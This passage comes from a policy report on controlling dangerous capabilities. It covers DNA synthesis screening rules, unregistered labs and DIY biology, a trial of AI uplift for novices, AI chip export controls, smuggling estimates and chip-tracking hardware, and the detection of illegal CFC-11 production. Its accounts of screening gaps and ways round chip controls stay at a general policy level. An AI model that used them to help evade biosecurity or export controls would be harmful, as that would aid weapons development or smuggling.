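| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, 2024 | Checks on sequences and customers, including for benchtop machines | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Screening by all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA, with audits and fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Screening by private suppliers, with offences for those that fail to comply | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

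The EU proposal goes further than the American policy because it would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. It would also require screening functions in benchtop machines. But member states would enforce it, so the quality of the audits could vary between countries.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that American rules could spread screening without a treaty. They estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. A foreign supplier that wants this business has to meet American standards, and may find it easier to screen all its orders than to run two systems. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

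They wrote before the November policy came out and had rules for the whole American market in mind. A policy that covers only federal grantees gives foreign suppliers less incentive to screen, especially since drug companies are among the largest buyers. Commercial pressure seems to work to some extent. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen, although China has no national rule. But the MIT test showed that such an attestation can mean little.

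A more serious weakness is that screening half of all orders doesn't halve the danger, because an attacker looks for a supplier that doesn't screen instead of choosing on price and quality as honest customers do. Zakaria and colleagues cite a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had a screening system that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and many are probably small. Still, researchers in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, mainly because few of those countries have clear rules.

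If such suppliers sell only to local customers, access to the American market gives them little reason to change. It can persuade large exporters to comply, which makes a dangerous order less convenient and perhaps slower, but other governments will have to deal with the rest. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that countries with no checks start with basic, cheap ones, because suppliers may give up altogether if regulators ask for the most advanced methods at once.

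### Laboratories found by accident

Some laboratories escape supervision because the authorities don't know they exist. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people at work, about a thousand laboratory mice, and refrigerators and freezers full of samples. Labels on some containers named pathogens, including HIV and the malaria parasite. The company that ran the laboratory sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

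Local officials then had trouble getting federal help. A committee of the House of Representatives later criticised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal disease agency, for not testing the samples. The authorities destroyed the samples, so nobody can now find out what all of them contained. Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, the man they said ran the business, over the sale of test kits and false statements to officials. They did not charge him with making a biological weapon, and the known facts fit a careless and dishonest business at least as well as a more sinister explanation.

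DNA screening would probably not have revealed the laboratory, which did not need synthetic DNA to keep samples and breed mice. A funding condition would not have applied to it. The United States has no general register of private laboratories, so no official could have noticed that this one was unregistered. A hose that broke local building rules led to the laboratory's discovery.

In early 2026 federal agents discovered another illegal laboratory, in a house near Las Vegas. Mehta and Hopkins say Chinese nationals ran it. Press reports linked the house to Zhu, who had been under arrest since 2023. If the link is right, the authorities took more than two years to search a second site connected with a man they were already prosecuting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* concludes that the American record of stopping biosecurity incidents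 is "defined more by luck than by design".

Chance discoveries are also a poor guide to how many such laboratories there are. One discovery a year suggests about ten hidden laboratories if accidents reveal one in ten each year, but about a hundred if they reveal one in a hundred, and nobody knows which rate is closer. Registration would help with businesses that are careless rather than criminal, since landlords, insurers and equipment sellers could ask for the registration number. It would do little about people who mean to stay hidden, unless someone who deals with them becomes suspicious.

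### Amateur biologists and the FBI

Most people who do biology outside institutions do it openly. The community-biology movement, also called do-it-yourself (DIY) biology, took shape in 2008, when Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded the network DIYbio in the Boston area. Genspace, a shared laboratory in Brooklyn, followed in 2010. Members of such laboratories take classes, make bacteria glow or test food for particular species. The microbes they use are usually harmless. Many laboratories have safety rules and decide who may use their equipment. In a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey would have missed anyone who avoids attention.

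The FBI's relations with amateurs began badly. In 2004 the artist Steve Kurtz, who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions, called an ambulance when his wife died in her sleep. The police saw his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

The FBI later tried a friendlier approach. Edward You, an agent in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, visited community laboratories and invited amateurs from several countries to a meeting in California in 2012. He wanted them to know whom to call if a newcomer asked disturbing questions or a stranger tried to misuse their equipment. Coordinators in the FBI's field offices are the local contacts. The FBI needs help from amateurs because its agents can't watch every home laboratory, while members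 of a shared laboratory can see what others there are doing.

Some amateurs, particularly in Europe, feared that the FBI was recruiting informants, and people who expect a raid will not report an awkward question. In 2011 the movement wrote its own codes of ethics, which call for safe and peaceful work, but it cannot enforce them on people who never join. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher who sold gene-editing kits, publicly injected himself with one of his own preparations. California responded with a law that requires a warning on such kits, which affects the seller more than the person using the kit at home.

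What the outreach has prevented is hard to measure, because there is no record of the people whom other members discourage. It reaches sociable amateurs who want advice and companionship, and they were unlikely to be dangerous in the first place. A loner could learn alone and would be noticed only by buying something or asking for help.

Stricter customer checks can also make it harder for members of community laboratories to order DNA, because they often lack the institutional email address and biosafety officer that suppliers look for. If suppliers turn them all away, some may buy from less careful companies or give up their hobby. A supplier could instead approve the laboratory as a customer and make its managers responsible for what members order, which would give amateurs a reason to join one.

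### Whether AI can replace training

Laboratory work is difficult, and that difficulty provides much of the protection against people working at home. In a randomised trial run between June and August 2025 and published in 2026, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI removes this obstacle. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps of building a virus.

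Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore gives no sign that AI turned beginners into competent virologists, but a difference of one person is too small to show much. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI was a hindrance) to 2.62.

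SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND examined transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by hand and hard to put into words, is a common explanation for such results, but it was not the only barrier here. This makes the trial less reassuring. The need for tacit knowledge might protect the public for a long time, but developers work constantly to make their models' advice more accurate. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show how beginners would do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

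Automation could also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI model to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein and cut its cost from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a standard protein is far easier than making a pathogen. A customer of such a laboratory would not need to do the experiment by hand, but would have to send instructions to a company that could refuse them. The November policy requires checks on synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, but lets the company running the laboratory decide whether to check an experiment.

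## AI chips: export controls, smuggling and tracking

A company that wants to train a frontier model needs data, algorithms and tens of thousands of advanced chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but only a few factories can make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments concentrate on chips: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply a chip, and the number of operations a chip performs is a rough measure of what its owner can do with it.

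The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are a hard test of the choke point because China is a rich state with its own chip industry.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

| Step | Who does it | What American rules restrict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Only ASML (Netherlands) makes the most advanced type | Advanced chipmaking tools for China | Older machines can still make good chips at a higher cost |
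| Fabrication and packaging | Mostly TSMC (Taiwan) | Chips from designers that the US has not cleared | A customer can conceal whom it is ordering for |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Sales to China | Stockpiles, and Chinese firms developing their own |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Asus and others | Certain buyers and destinations | Many honest customers in many countries |
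| Resale | Hundreds of traders | The same buyers and destinations | Traders have little to lose and are hard to trace |
| Data centres | Operators all over the world | Large amounts of computing for Chinese companies | An operator may not know or reveal who uses the chips |

Control is strongest at the first step, the machines used to make chips. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, are too big to smuggle and need the company's engineers to install and maintain them. The Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the restrictions on chipmaking equipment as a main reason why producing AI chips in large numbers is costly for China.

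Next, the factory has to know who its real customer is. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC had stopped supplying in 2020. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories and packaging firms must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer has been cleared or the firms can show otherwise.

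At the packaging plant, workers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This memory has only three main producers, so it is also a choke point. The United States restricted its export in December 2024, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

Chips are harder to control once they are finished. They are small, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and pass through several companies before anyone switches them on. Sales records don't reliably show where they end up. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips operate there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Companies often pay through Singapore for goods that go straight to another country, so the gap is not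 evidence of smuggling. But it leaves inspectors with much the same problem as the officials who tried to trace centrifuge parts through Khan's trading companies.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules restricted chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, then produced two chips for China, the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so Nvidia could sell them legally. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover them.

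Since then the US government has both tightened and loosened the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The seller must check its customers and have the chips tested in the United States, and it may ship to China no more than half the volume it sells to American users. Little trade followed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August 2026 company statement that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

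A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally ended the Diffusion Rule and added new restrictions. As of early December, exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to:

- China, where BIS considers H200-class chips case by case and normally refuses anything faster.
- Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.
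- The United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only pre-approved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- A data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies.

The last item is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they may not buy. BIS rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million of these units, or about 760 H100s. Those chips would need about a year at 40% of their top speed to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

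It is unclear whether BIS may regulate rented computing. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress has not passed that law, so a company that challenges the rule in court would have a serious argument.

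### How many chips reach China

Estimates of smuggling have wide ranges, because successful smugglers leave few records. In a 2025 paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist used a probabilistic model based on public reporting to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers may offer the same ones.

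Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips were smuggled through the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100 chip). Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch's median estimate was 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is roughly the documented total, and the rest of the range depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

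Customs records provide a separate check on smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap supports the larger estimates but doesn't prove them, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

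Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the known diversion of chips was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's median estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of all AI computing capacity in China.

The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing stock. If they were a third of China's stock, China had about 9% of the world's total. Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it produces with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is three times the median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. The capacity of newly sold chips grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the total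 stock grows equally fast, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 will make up little more than 1% of it by the end of 2026.

At 40% of top speed, about 32,000 H100s could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in three months, so 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 20 such training runs at once. Many buyers split the smuggled chips and use some to answer users' questions rather than to train models, but a single well-connected developer could still get enough to train a serious model. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

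The controls have therefore probably limited how much computing power China has, without keeping any particular Chinese developer from training a large model. The effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

### Prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought several cases, mostly against middlemen. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December it announced that the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch's median estimate.

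The largest case so far came in March 2026, when prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that revelations about diverted Super Micro servers led Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks to demand a suspension of export licences for China and intermediaries in South-East Asia. Nvidia said it had not known of the scheme and followed the rules strictly. A court has yet to test the indictment.

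A single inspection can only establish where chips are on the day of the visit. HeadTopics reports that American officials made an on-site check at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in June 2025. By November 2026 the company was under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling, according to Infobae. Megaspeed says that it complies with export laws and will cooperate.

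Insiders can see what happens between inspections. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which still needed House approval. It would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. The deadline addresses the kind of delay that kept Norwegian customs' list from helping in the Breivik case ("Chemicals for drugs and bombs"). According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill's sponsor says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million.

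### A register of chip owners

A register would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and every later change of owner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A data centre can be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, whereas nearly all the chips come from a few factories. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left.

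They would not have to check every chip. Suppose that a share q of the chips on an owner's list is missing, and that inspectors choose n chips from the list at random. The chance that they find at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − q)^n

If an owner of 10,000 chips has secretly sold 200 of them, or 2%, checking a random sample of 150 gives inspectors a 95% chance of discovering the sale. The sample needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips hardly depends on the total number, so inspectors could supervise a very large data centre with a modest sample.

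A register requires a law and enough inspectors, but no new technology. It would fail if a factory left some chips out of its reports, or if the registered owner was a shell company that disappeared before anyone visited. Inspectors also need permission to enter. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be politically difficult because a country that admits foreign inspectors reveals how much computing it has. Companies are likely to object too, since a competitor could learn a good deal about their plans from a list of their chips.

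### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check saves most of the visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

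100 × t

kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km, which rules out China. It can delay its answer to seem further away, but it can't seem closer. Real cables take detours, so an honest chip often looks more distant than it is, and the method works best with many servers. It is also too coarse to place a chip on one side of a nearby border.

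Location checks are vulnerable because someone could extract a chip's secret key and have another device near the server answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect the checks to need chips with better protection against tampering. This protection matters most against a government with a good laboratory. A reseller who wants a quick profit would probably find it easier to buy chips without location checks than to extract a key.

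The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips and require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion. According to Infobae, the bill accepts physical inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chip itself as verification. Signals are the hardest to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest.

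Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they never put this in writing and the company has not confirmed it. Nvidia already has a product that lets customers monitor their chips and can detect which country the chips are in. According to The Standard, the company announced shortly before hearings in Congress that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology. This suggests that the industry worried more about cost and customers' reactions than about the engineering.

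The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration had given technical advice on the measures without endorsing them. On 3 December the measures were still pending. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

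The act would not allow anyone to switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country. Someone would still have to recover it, and American officials can't seize a server in Shenzhen. They could stop the company that bought the chip from buying more, but this would only have an effect if the company still existed and wanted more chips.

### Hardware that reports or limits use

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms that might help with this and sorted them by purpose: monitoring use, verifying owners' claims, and enforcing limits. Ansari also rated each mechanism's readiness, from ready for use to speculative. The monitoring mechanisms vary considerably in readiness.

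| Mechanism | Readiness according to Ansari | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready | Omit chips that companies run for themselves |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Ready where the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Near-term | A refused customer can try another provider |
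| Measuring a site's electricity use | Ready for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| A counter of operations inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

The counter would be the most useful for enforcing a compute threshold, and engineers have proposed three ways to build it. One design spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, and each circuit stops working when a prepaid allowance runs out. The circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but a skilled attacker could reach them because they have no shared protective enclosure. Another design puts a guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and an attacker has to defeat only one device. The cheapest design uses the performance counters that H100s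 already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against determined cheating, because Nvidia built those counters to find faults and software can reach them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, it would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the guard processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. The timing matters because a rule on chip design works only while a few firms make the chips, and China is building up its own production.

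Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler limit on how fast the cables between groups of chips can carry data. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry enough data to answer users' questions but not enough to train one large model across many groups. The limit would need only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to guard the cables. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit.

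The industry objects most strongly to hardware that can stop a chip from working. In August 2025, after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, the company publicly rejected both backdoors and kill switches, arguing that attackers could exploit them. Foreign buyers also have reason to worry that a switch under American control could disable their hospitals' and banks' computers in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Some might then choose Chinese chips, which would weaken the choke point. Foster nevertheless plans to propose in 2027 that every advanced chip be required to verify a licence before it connects.

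Ansari argues that governance hardware is good enough if inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it, even if it can be broken. Nuclear inspectors use seals on equipment in the same way. This standard suits a treaty between governments that admit inspectors, but it does little about a buyer whom no inspector visits.

### Chips already sold and graphics cards

All of these mechanisms work best on unsold chips. A government can require new chips to report their location, but it can't install a protected key in an H100 already running at an unknown location, and a smuggler's customer will not volunteer to install tracking software. The November rule is meant to cover legally bought chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner who starts using them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese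 companies needs a new authorisation. Owners have a reason to comply only if they expect to buy more American chips.

Old chips become less important to the race at the frontier because new ones are faster and far more numerous, but they can remain dangerous. As better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability, a stock of chips that is too small to produce a dangerous capability today may become large enough, provided the chips still work. A treaty would therefore have to account for chips sold before it began as well as for new production ("Hidden data centres under a proposed AI treaty").

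Consumer graphics cards are even harder to control because shops sell them for video games, but fast ones can also run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the fastest cards to China. But the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found Nvidia's 5090, a gaming card, openly offered for sale on Chinese social media alongside the H100 and H200. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was no shortage.

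These cards are poorly suited to training a frontier model. A 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and lacks the fast links that let thousands of data-centre chips work together. A register that included these cards would have to cover millions of households to find very few people capable of large-scale training. But without such a register, chip controls can't stop an owner from downloading an open-weight model that fits on the card and altering it at home.

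## A banned gas: how unknown factories were found from the air

A register of AI chips can start from a few known factories. In the 2010s, the officials who protect the ozone layer had a harder problem, because they didn't know who was producing a banned gas or where. The gas was CFC-11, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. It destroys ozone, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to end production of CFC-11 by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006.

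Scientists discovered the new production by measuring the air thousands of kilometres away. The producers included small, hidden factories in China. Emissions fell back within about a year of the announcement.

### A decline that slowed

Even without new production, CFC-11 still leaks into the air from old foam and equipment. As this stock empties, the leaks should shrink and the gas's concentration in the atmosphere should fall faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline slowed instead. At remote measuring stations, the concentration fell by a steady 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after 2012.

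A short calculation turns this slowdown into an estimate of emissions. If the gas survives for T years on average, a share 1/T of it breaks down each year. If the total nevertheless falls by only a smaller share d, new emissions must be replacing

1/T − d

of the total each year. With the 57.5-year lifetime that Montzka and colleagues used, about 1.74% breaks down each year. A decline of 0.85% therefore means that emissions were replacing 0.89%. From 2014 to 2018 the decline averaged about 0.5%, so emissions were replacing 1.24%. The air held about 7% less CFC-11 by then, which makes the increase in emissions roughly 30%.

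Montzka and colleagues used more detailed models and estimated that emissions rose by 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

Under the formula, the decline could also slow without any new emissions if winds carried less CFC-11 into the stratosphere, where it breaks down. When the researchers simulated the actual winds, air movements could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the gap in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. In simulations with constant emissions, the gap did not grow.

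Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii first suggested that the extra CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also had more of other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to start leaking about twice as fast. If the gas had come from demolished buildings, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which used most of it in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

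### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country the gas came from. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Instruments there recorded a spike in CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such change.

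To find where the spikes came from, the researchers used computer models of the winds to simulate how pollution from each area would reach the stations. They then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the measurements. If spikes arrive mostly when the wind has crossed a certain province, the estimate of that province's emissions goes up. Many readings under different winds narrow the area further.

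The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth. They published the result in May 2019. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The treaty's scientific panel (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*) estimates that this was 60% of the global rise, plus or minus 40 percentage points. The stations' measurements narrowed the source to a region with many factories but did not identify the ones responsible.

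### What the foam makers admitted

Before the second study came out, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, approached 25 companies that made foam or its ingredients. Global Insulation reports that 18 of them, in ten provinces, were using CFC-11. In *Blowing It* (July 2018), EIA called this common practice across the industry and calculated that it could explain most of the new emissions.

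Companies used CFC-11 because of its price and quality. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reports that one company said the legal substitute cost about $150 more per tonne and worked less well. Another estimated that 99% of its products contained CFC-11 and that only large, prominent companies used the substitute. Fines ranged from $750 to $150,000.

Local enforcement was weak in ways that no new law would fix. One company told EIA that local officials warned it before inspections, so it could close and its workers could hide. Another company kept some of the legal substitute "just for show". The producers of the gas moved often, and the foam makers were reluctant to reveal where those producers were.

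Companies talking to a possible customer may exaggerate, and EIA did not pick them at random. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* later reported independent laboratory tests that confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated. The Chinese authorities found less when they checked 19 foam companies. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, they found CFC-11 at one, cleared 12 and were still investigating six. The gap could mean that EIA's contacts boasted, or that companies had time to clean up, since the inspectors came after the story was in the newspapers.

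### China closes the factories

China enforced the ban before 2018, but on a very small scale. China Daily reported that from 2010 to mid-2018 the authorities handled 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it. The unexplained emissions, at 13,000 tonnes a year, exceeded that amount in less than two and a half days.

The campaign that followed was much larger. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), China's submission to the treaty's members, describes the campaign. In July 2018 officials demolished two hidden factories, one behind a seafood-processing workshop, and in May 2019 they destroyed another. Between August and October 2018 inspectors visited 1,172 companies and tested products from 394. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000). A second round in 2019 covered 656 companies and found suspect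 samples at 37, which laboratories then retested.

China also monitored the source of the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 plants in the country generated it, as a by-product of making other chemicals. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept inspectors at these plants every day, in two-week shifts, and ordered the plants to install meters that report their output. Watching 16 known plants is far easier than searching for workshops that move, and it works even if local officials warn the foam makers. Ten chemical companies also set up a hotline, with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, sales or use.

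These figures are the government's own. The atmosphere provided an independent check.

### What happened to the emissions

| Event | Date | Time since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions start to rise | 2013 | |
| Scientists announce the rise and point to eastern Asia | May 2018 | About 5 years |
| EIA reports on the foam makers, and China demolishes two factories | July 2018 | About 5 years |
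| Scientists place much of the rise in eastern China | May 2019 | About 6 years |
| Global emissions return to their earlier level | 2019 | About 6 years |
| Scientists publish the decline | February 2021 | About 8 years |

Chipperfield and colleagues report that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, which accounts for about 60% of the global decline. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other industrial gases. The COVID-19 pandemic cannot explain these changes, because the decline came before it.

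The inspections probably explain much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some producers may have stopped before scientists announced their findings. Factories that make CFC-11 also tend to release its raw material and a related gas, CFC-12. In eastern China, emissions of these two gases fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, so production had probably begun to fall in 2017 or 2018. One possible reason is the government's wider campaign against pollution, which a company representative had complained about to EIA.

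The seizures were also small. Together, the three demolished factories held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. If enforcement caused most of the decline, it must have worked mainly by deterring uncaught producers or cutting off their raw material.

The damage to the ozone layer was limited. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions up to 2019 will delay the layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years, and the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 0.5 to 3.1 years. If emissions had stayed high, the delay would have been much longer.

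### Why enforcement reached small producers

CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades, so producers could hide their factories but not their combined emissions. Scientists could detect those emissions without permission to enter China and without suspecting anyone in particular. The global measurements could also show whether producers had just moved to another country, because emissions would then have fallen in China but not worldwide.

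It helped that foam makers could stop using the banned gas without going out of business. They had a legal substitute that cost slightly more, and their customers wanted insulation, whatever gas was in it. People who use methamphetamine, however, want that drug or something like it, so when the police close one producer, others have a reason to take its place ("Chemicals for drugs and bombs").

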